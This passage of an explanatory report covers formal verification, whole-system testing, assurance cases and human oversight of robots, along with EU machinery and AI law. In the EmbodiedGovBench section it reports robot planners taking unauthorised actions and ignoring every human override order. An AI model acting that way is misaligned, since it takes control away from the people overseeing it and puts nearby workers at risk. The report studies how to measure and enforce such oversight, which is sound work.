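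Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a long-term project that used the method on working robots. Mobile robots in offices and care homes repeatedly ran probabilistic checks as part of their control software while their maps changed. Other researchers have accounted for the error rates of learned perception, for example in a system that manages the driver's attention in a car with shared control. To model people, researchers have estimated human error rates from expert judgement, learned behaviour patterns from records, and used a psychological model of a driver.

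Synthesis can also use probabilities when a human operator and a robot share control. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, model the operator's commands as partly random, for example because of fatigue or confusion. They blend these commands with the robot's and choose the robot's commands so that the combined behaviour meets the specification. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, consider switching control between the operator and the robot. Their model includes the operator's changing mental state, and they trade off the operator's effort against the probability of meeting the specification.

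These guarantees hold only if the model of the person is accurate. If the designer assumes that workers repeat a missed order 80% of the time, but tired workers rarely do, the calculated risk for the quiet shop will be less than half the true risk.

### What researchers have verified

The most recent broad survey, *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025), covers 181 papers from 2007 to 2024, selected from 20,764 search results. Some papers used more than one method.

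| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Checking rules while the robot runs | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Synthesis of plans | 17 |
| Synthesis of controllers | 15 |
| Formal specification only | 6 |

Model checking may look more dominant than it is, because the researchers searched for it by name, along with theorem proving and runtime checking. They also left out two large databases that didn't suit their search method. They report growing use of synthesis and probabilistic methods.

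The survey covers robots that can move in space, in the air, in water or on the ground, alone or in groups, so it probably leaves out many robot arms fixed to a bench. It doesn't yet break the papers down by application, so it doesn't show how much of this work concerns shops, farms or hospitals. Only 31 of the papers applied formal methods to a robot with a learned component, though the number has been rising since 2018.

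### Machine-checking the purpose framework

Several parts of Baldassarre and colleagues' purpose framework are precise enough for a machine to check, including triangular alignment, at least in a finite domain. If somebody has written both encodings and the alignment function as formulas, a program can compare the two goals in every arrangement. Twelve fruits have 16.8 million arrangements, which is too many for an owner to label, but a program that checks a million a second would finish in about 17 seconds. Any disagreement it finds is a counterexample that the owner can look at, such as a crate with one plum among the limes.

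A program can also check the sensing condition. It groups all the states that the robot encodes the same way, then reports any group in which the owner's verdict differs from one state to another. For example, it would report the group containing the real and the plastic banana when the robot uses only the camera.

Arbitration rules are also suitable for proof. For the visiting robot, a program can confirm that a cap on the priority of visits makes the robot prefer charging whenever the battery is at 20% or less. With whole-number priorities from 0 to 7 and battery levels in steps of 1%, there are 8 × 21 = 168 cases, and the robot prefers charging in all of them. If the user can also choose a priority of 8, the program finds one failure among 189 cases, a tie between visiting and charging at exactly 20%. For a robot that chooses by softmax, a probabilistic checker could calculate how often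 it makes the wrong choice.

A logic solver could also test the framework's definitions. If it searched for a goal containing an outcome with negative utility, it would immediately find the sign error in the 2025 version.

It is unclear whether anyone has run such checks on a robot that uses the purpose framework. One expert judged whether the drives that Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues generated from speech were valid. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a close parallel, a home assistant called the Care-O-bot. Researchers used model checking on the rules it uses to choose its behaviour. They also provided support for verifying new behaviours that users create from existing ones. A robot that acquires missions from its users would need similar support.

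Learned encodings are much harder to check. If a neural network classifies camera images as "ripe" or "unripe", a program can't check every possible image. The number of possible 640 by 480 colour images has more than two million digits. Methods for verifying neural networks can avoid listing every image, but they still need a precise property to prove, and nobody has a formula for what the owner means by ripe. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a general trade-off in which explicit rules are often easier to verify, while learned components typically scale better.

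A designer can still verify the decisions that follow from the encoding. One way is to check that the robot never breaks a safety rule, whatever value the network outputs. This works for "start no task during a hold", which doesn't depend on ripeness, but not for "put only ripe bananas in the crate". For that rule, the designer can measure the network's error rate and use it in a probabilistic model, as long as the shop's lighting and fruit resemble those in the measurements.

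Open-ended learning adds another difficulty because a proof covers only the program the designer checked. If the robot later learns a new encoding or generates its own mission, the designer has to repeat any check that the change could affect. A check that takes three seconds could run each time the robot adopts a mission, but one that takes 12 hours would delay the mission until the next day.

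## Testing the whole robot and its human overseers

A proof that the fruit robot's decision program starts no task during a hold covers only one part of the system. When a worker says "stop", the microphone also has to pick up the word, the speech recogniser has to identify it, the supervisor has to pass on the stop command, and the brakes have to work. If the decision program never fails and each of the other four parts works 99% of the time, independently of the rest, the robot obeys 0.99⁴ ≈ 96% of orders to stop. This figure leaves out the cases where the worker doesn't notice that the robot needs stopping.

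Parts that work correctly on their own can still work badly together. For example, the Safe-ROS supervisor kept stopping a robot whose navigation software drove close to walls. Designers therefore have to test the complete robot, and eventually the people who will oversee it.

### Simulation, laboratory and field

Testing usually starts in simulation, where a designer can test 10,000 stop orders overnight and include dangerous cases, such as a child running under the robot's arm. But the simulated microphone has only the kinds of noise that somebody programmed, and the simulated worker always behaves as the model predicts.

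A laboratory trial adds real sensors, motors and brakes. It can reveal that the arm takes 0.3 seconds longer to stop when it holds a full crate, or that the camera fails in low light. The testers still choose the situations, and the volunteers know they are in a test.

A field trial in the shop exposes the robot to unplanned events, such as a radio playing a song with the word "stop" in it, but it reveals little about rare failures. If workers give 20 stop orders a day, it would take about four years without a failure to be 95% confident that the robot ignores fewer than one order in 10,000. When a field trial reveals a new failure, the designer can recreate it in simulation and run thousands of variations. Most experiments in the PILLAR-Robots research papers stopped at the first two stages.

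*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) points out that simulation and testing, unlike model checking, explore only some of a system's behaviours. But a model may leave out parts of the real system, such as the radio, so the designer needs both kinds of evidence and a way to combine them.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw one, has symbols for claims (called goals), the strategies that divide them into smaller claims, the context in which they apply, and the evidence (called solutions).

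Suppose the top claim is that workers can stop the fruit robot before it hurts anyone, and the context is one shop during opening hours. The designer might divide the claim like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot registers a spoken "stop" | Trials in the shop at its noisiest |
| After registering the order, it starts no new task | Model checking of the decision program |
| The arm halts before it reaches anyone | Braking tests with the heaviest crate |
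| Workers notice danger and give the order in time | Trials with the shop's own staff |

The layout makes missing evidence easy to spot, but readers are more likely to overlook a missing claim, such as the claim that someone is always within earshot of the robot.

The argument also goes out of date. If the manufacturer fits a stronger motor, the braking tests no longer apply, and somebody has to find every claim that depends on them. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found this maintenance largely manual, costly and prone to error.

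### Updating the argument when the robot changes

In November 2025, Abeywickrama and colleagues proposed a framework for keeping an assurance case up to date in three phases. During design, engineers verify models of the robot and link the results to claims. While the robot runs, monitors reopen a claim if one of its assumptions fails or confidence in it falls below a threshold, such as 0.95. After a change to the robot, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which to re-verify first, based on cost and importance for safety.

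They have implemented only the design phase. Their software connects PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to a tool for drawing assurance cases. Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties to check, the software runs PRISM again and rewrites the argument so that each property has its own claim with the new result attached. Engineers still have to link the results from RoboChart, the other verification tool, by hand.

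In the illustrative case study, a wheeled robot measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. Above one radiation level it slows down (Caution mode), and above a higher one it halts and waits for people to retrieve it (Emergency Retrieval mode). In both modes it ignores steering and speed commands from its operator, who might otherwise drive it further into danger. The RoboChart analysis showed that the component controlling these modes, which has 209 states, always has a possible next step. PRISM calculated quantities such as the probability of entering a forbidden zone.

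One of the published PRISM properties shows a limit of rewriting arguments automatically. Its description promises that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode, but the formula requires, with probability 1, only

F (warning-level radiation and Caution mode)

A robot that ignored nine warnings and slowed down at the tenth would satisfy this. A robot that always responded correctly would not, if there was any chance of a mission without warning-level radiation. A formula closer to the description is

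G (warning-level radiation → F (Caution or Emergency Retrieval mode))

The software keeps each claim up to date with its latest result, but a person still has to check that the formula correctly expresses the claim.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also compare their approach with AI principles published by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US, which call for safety documents to be updated as the system changes. The researchers made this comparison themselves, so it doesn't amount to a regulator's approval.

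### EmbodiedGovBench

Most robot benchmarks measure whether a robot completes its task. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) proposes one that measures whether people can keep the robot within limits while it works. It has seven dimensions: unauthorised actions, degraded operating conditions, recovery from failure, rules that must carry over to new places, software upgrades, human override, and the completeness of records.

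In their example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug it can't see and may open a cabinet only with a supervisor's approval. One robot opens the cabinet anyway. Another asks, gets approval after 1.2 seconds, and then opens it. Both deliver the mug, so a benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rate them equally.

The experiment covered five of the seven dimensions, with 25 simulated household scenarios for each. In about a fifth of the scenarios, no action satisfied every rule. Qin and colleagues compared four planners. One imitates SayCan and chooses actions that seem feasible, one is designed only to finish the task, one writes its own code to combine skills, and one adds a filter that checks permissions, software versions and human orders.

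| Measure | SayCan-style | Task only | Code-writing | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.0% | 69.6% |
| Unauthorised share of actions, in permission tests | 4.7% | 34.1% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Recovery score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Upgrades detected | 68% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Human overrides obeyed | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Overall score | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

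The first three planners complete almost the same share of tasks but differ widely in how often they break rules. The filter lowers the completion rate partly because that rate includes tasks finished after an order to stop, which are hardly successes. In the override scenarios, where a person may give such an order, the planner with the filter completed only 52% of tasks, compared with 100% for two planners that ignored every order.

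The overall score can mislead too. The SayCan-style planner gets 0.72 without obeying a single override. Because it never responds, its response delay is recorded as zero, the best possible value. A buyer should therefore look at each dimension separately, as Qin and colleagues recommend, and might require a minimum override score, however high the other scores are.

On upgrades, the planner with the filter detected every change and violated no new permissions, but scored only 0.32 for adapting its plan. The recovery scores hardly differ because, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, the scenarios didn't test recovery hard enough.

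The planner with the filter also had an advantage, since its filter contains the same checks the benchmark looks for. Qin and colleagues added the SayCan-style and code-writing planners partly to answer this objection, but both are simplified imitations of the original systems. The paper gives two different figures for how often the code-writing planner detected degraded conditions, 40% in the text and 88% in a table. The researchers wrote the rules for correct behaviour themselves, and they have no evidence yet that a high score predicts fewer incidents in real use. Success in all 25 override scenarios is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 11%.

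### Testing the people who oversee the robot

In EmbodiedGovBench, the human order arrives at a scheduled time. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that simulation alone is a poor way to judge the timing of human override, because a real overseer may not be watching.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, May 2026) offers a framework for describing what overseers do, which separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the AI system, the task, any people who work with the system, and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the overseers, their tools, and the rules and staffing that govern their work. Overseers monitor the task layer, assess risks, decide what to do, and intervene if necessary. One person can have a role in both layers, like a shop worker who packs fruit beside the robot and also has to watch it.

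The oversight layer often has several levels. A worker can stop the fruit robot in real time, an engineer at the manufacturer can look for patterns across months of records, and a compliance officer can enforce legal duties. Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They didn't apply the framework to robots, but their conditions for successful monitoring and intervention can be turned into tests.

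An overseer can catch a fault only if the relevant information is available and they notice it and interpret it correctly. A tester can check this by staging faults, such as a lime labelled as a lemon, and asking the worker afterwards what was wrong. If the screen shows only "lemon, crate 4", the worker doesn't have the information needed to spot the fault, and training won't help. Staged faults should be rare and spread over whole shifts, because a worker who expects a fault every few minutes will watch more closely than one who sees a fault once a week. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

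Testers should report how often the overseer responds too late, because an average hides the slow responses, and takeover times in driving studies vary enormously. Suppose a fault sends a robot arm towards a colleague's hand, which it will reach in 3 seconds. On average, the worker overseeing it takes 1.2 seconds to notice, 0.6 to decide and 0.7 to reach the stop button, and the arm takes 0.3 to stop. The total is 2.8 seconds, which is just in time, but a worker who takes half a second longer to notice is too late. The worker also needs permission to press the button and must be willing to interrupt a busy shift.

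Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Suppose a robot working alone puts 40 of 1,000 fruits in the wrong crate. A worker corrects 30 of these mistakes but also moves 20 correctly sorted fruits to the wrong crate. That leaves 10 + 20 = 30 mistakes, a quarter fewer than the robot makes alone. If the worker had wrongly moved 35 fruits, there would have been 45 mistakes, more than without oversight. A test of oversight therefore needs to count the mistakes the worker introduces as well as the ones the worker corrects.

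The same tests can cover the slower levels of oversight. If a worker reports the same labelling error five times, the tester can check whether the reports reach an engineer and whether anything changes.

### Records of why the robot acted

When a whole-robot test fails, testers need to find out which part caused it. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a person. Without a record, neither the driver nor a safety representative can tell whether the fault lay in the sensors or the training data.

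*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes a design that keeps such records. All the robot's information passes through, or is copied to, a central component that contains a rational agent and an "explainer". The explainer stores the sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and which plan the agent chose and why. If the fruit robot carried on after a worker said "stop", these records would narrow down the cause:

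| What the records show | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| No "stop" in the audio | Microphone |
| "Stop" in the audio, but no belief that anyone said it | Speech recogniser |
| The belief is present, but the agent chose a new task | Decision program |
| The agent chose to halt, but the arm kept moving | Supervisor, motors or brakes |

The design would also let people ask about actions the robot has not taken. In the paper's example, a nuclear inspector asks a robot why it can't go to a point. The agent tries to select a plan for going there without carrying it out, and the explainer reports that the point is too close to a storage drum. Testers could ask about every safety rule this way in simulation before a field trial. Each answer covers one question in one situation, so it is weaker evidence than model checking, but an inspector can understand it without reading a formula.

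The paper, released in June 2026 with a title page dated October 2022, describes a design its researchers had not yet built. The design's explanations also depend on the agent's beliefs. If the camera mistakes a shadow for a crate, the robot will explain that a crate is in the way, so the paper suggests also showing the operator the image. This still does not explain why a neural network classified the shadow as a crate.

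Designers have to plan for such records. In EmbodiedGovBench's permission tests, three of the four planners scored zero for the completeness of their records because they didn't log whether an action was allowed.

### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, will be the main law on stopping and supervising robots in European shops, farms and warehouses. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to a table of corrected dates by IBF Solutions.

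Under the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2026), stop controls take priority over start controls. With limited exceptions, such as hand-held machines, a machine needs an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode. Once triggered, the stop order lasts until someone deliberately releases it. The release may permit a restart but must not cause one. A lost network connection must not prevent the machine from stopping. The emergency stop is a backup to other safeguards and can't replace them. A designer who copied the radiation robot's rule of ignoring its operator would have to make an exception for the emergency stop.

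Other duties concern human supervisors. Section 1.1.6, which Certifico reproduces, requires manufacturers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration. According to the equipment maker HMS Networks, Section 3.2.4 requires that a supervisor can receive information remotely from an autonomous mobile machine.

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. As Gaube and colleagues note, Article 14 requires people to oversee such systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave. These duties would originally have applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Under EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, the European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

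| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products it still covers directly |
| By 2 August 2028 | AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation |

A robot can still fall under the AI Act directly because of what it does. Annex III, for example, includes emotion recognition, which a care robot might use.

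Ståhl and Romani object that the change leaves workers' protections uncertain until August 2028. Manufacturers can follow the standards written for the AI Act until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. The duties for AI in other regulated products also start in August 2028, so machinery doesn't lag behind them. The general duties on stopping apply from January 2027, whether or not a machine contains AI. The gap concerns AI-specific duties, such as the oversight and record-keeping that would help after the forklift accident.

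### Which duties a proof can support

Several of the Machinery Regulation's duties are precise enough to write as formulas, so an assurance case could use a verification result as evidence that they are met.

| Duty | Formal evidence | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop takes priority over start | Model checking with the two orders arriving in every sequence | Whether the robot registers the order |
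| The emergency stop works in every mode | A check that the stop order leads to a halt from every state | Button, wiring and brakes |
| Releasing the emergency stop doesn't restart the machine | Proof that nothing starts before a separate start order | Whether staff confuse the two controls |
| A lost connection doesn't prevent stopping | A model in which the connection can fail at any step | Faults in the real network |
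| Emergency stop controls are easy to see and reach | None | Trials with staff |
| Monitoring doesn't require lengthy concentration | None | Observation over whole shifts |

The third duty would catch a fault in the fruit robot. After the designer corrected its decision program, it started no task during a hold, but it could start a waiting task as soon as the worker released it. The regulation allows this after an ordinary stop in automatic mode, provided it creates no hazard. After an emergency stop, the program must instead satisfy

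G (emergency stop released → (no task begins W worker gives a start order))

The corrected program doesn't satisfy this because it has no separate start order. A model checker would return a counterexample in which the worker releases the button while still reaching into the crate, and the robot starts sorting the limes.

Formal results can also provide evidence that a designer has met part of a duty that depends on people. For example, the designer could prove that the robot's software sends an alert within a second of detecting a fault. But the designer has to run the trial to learn whether a worker at the end of an eight-hour shift notices the alert, understands it and reaches the button in time.
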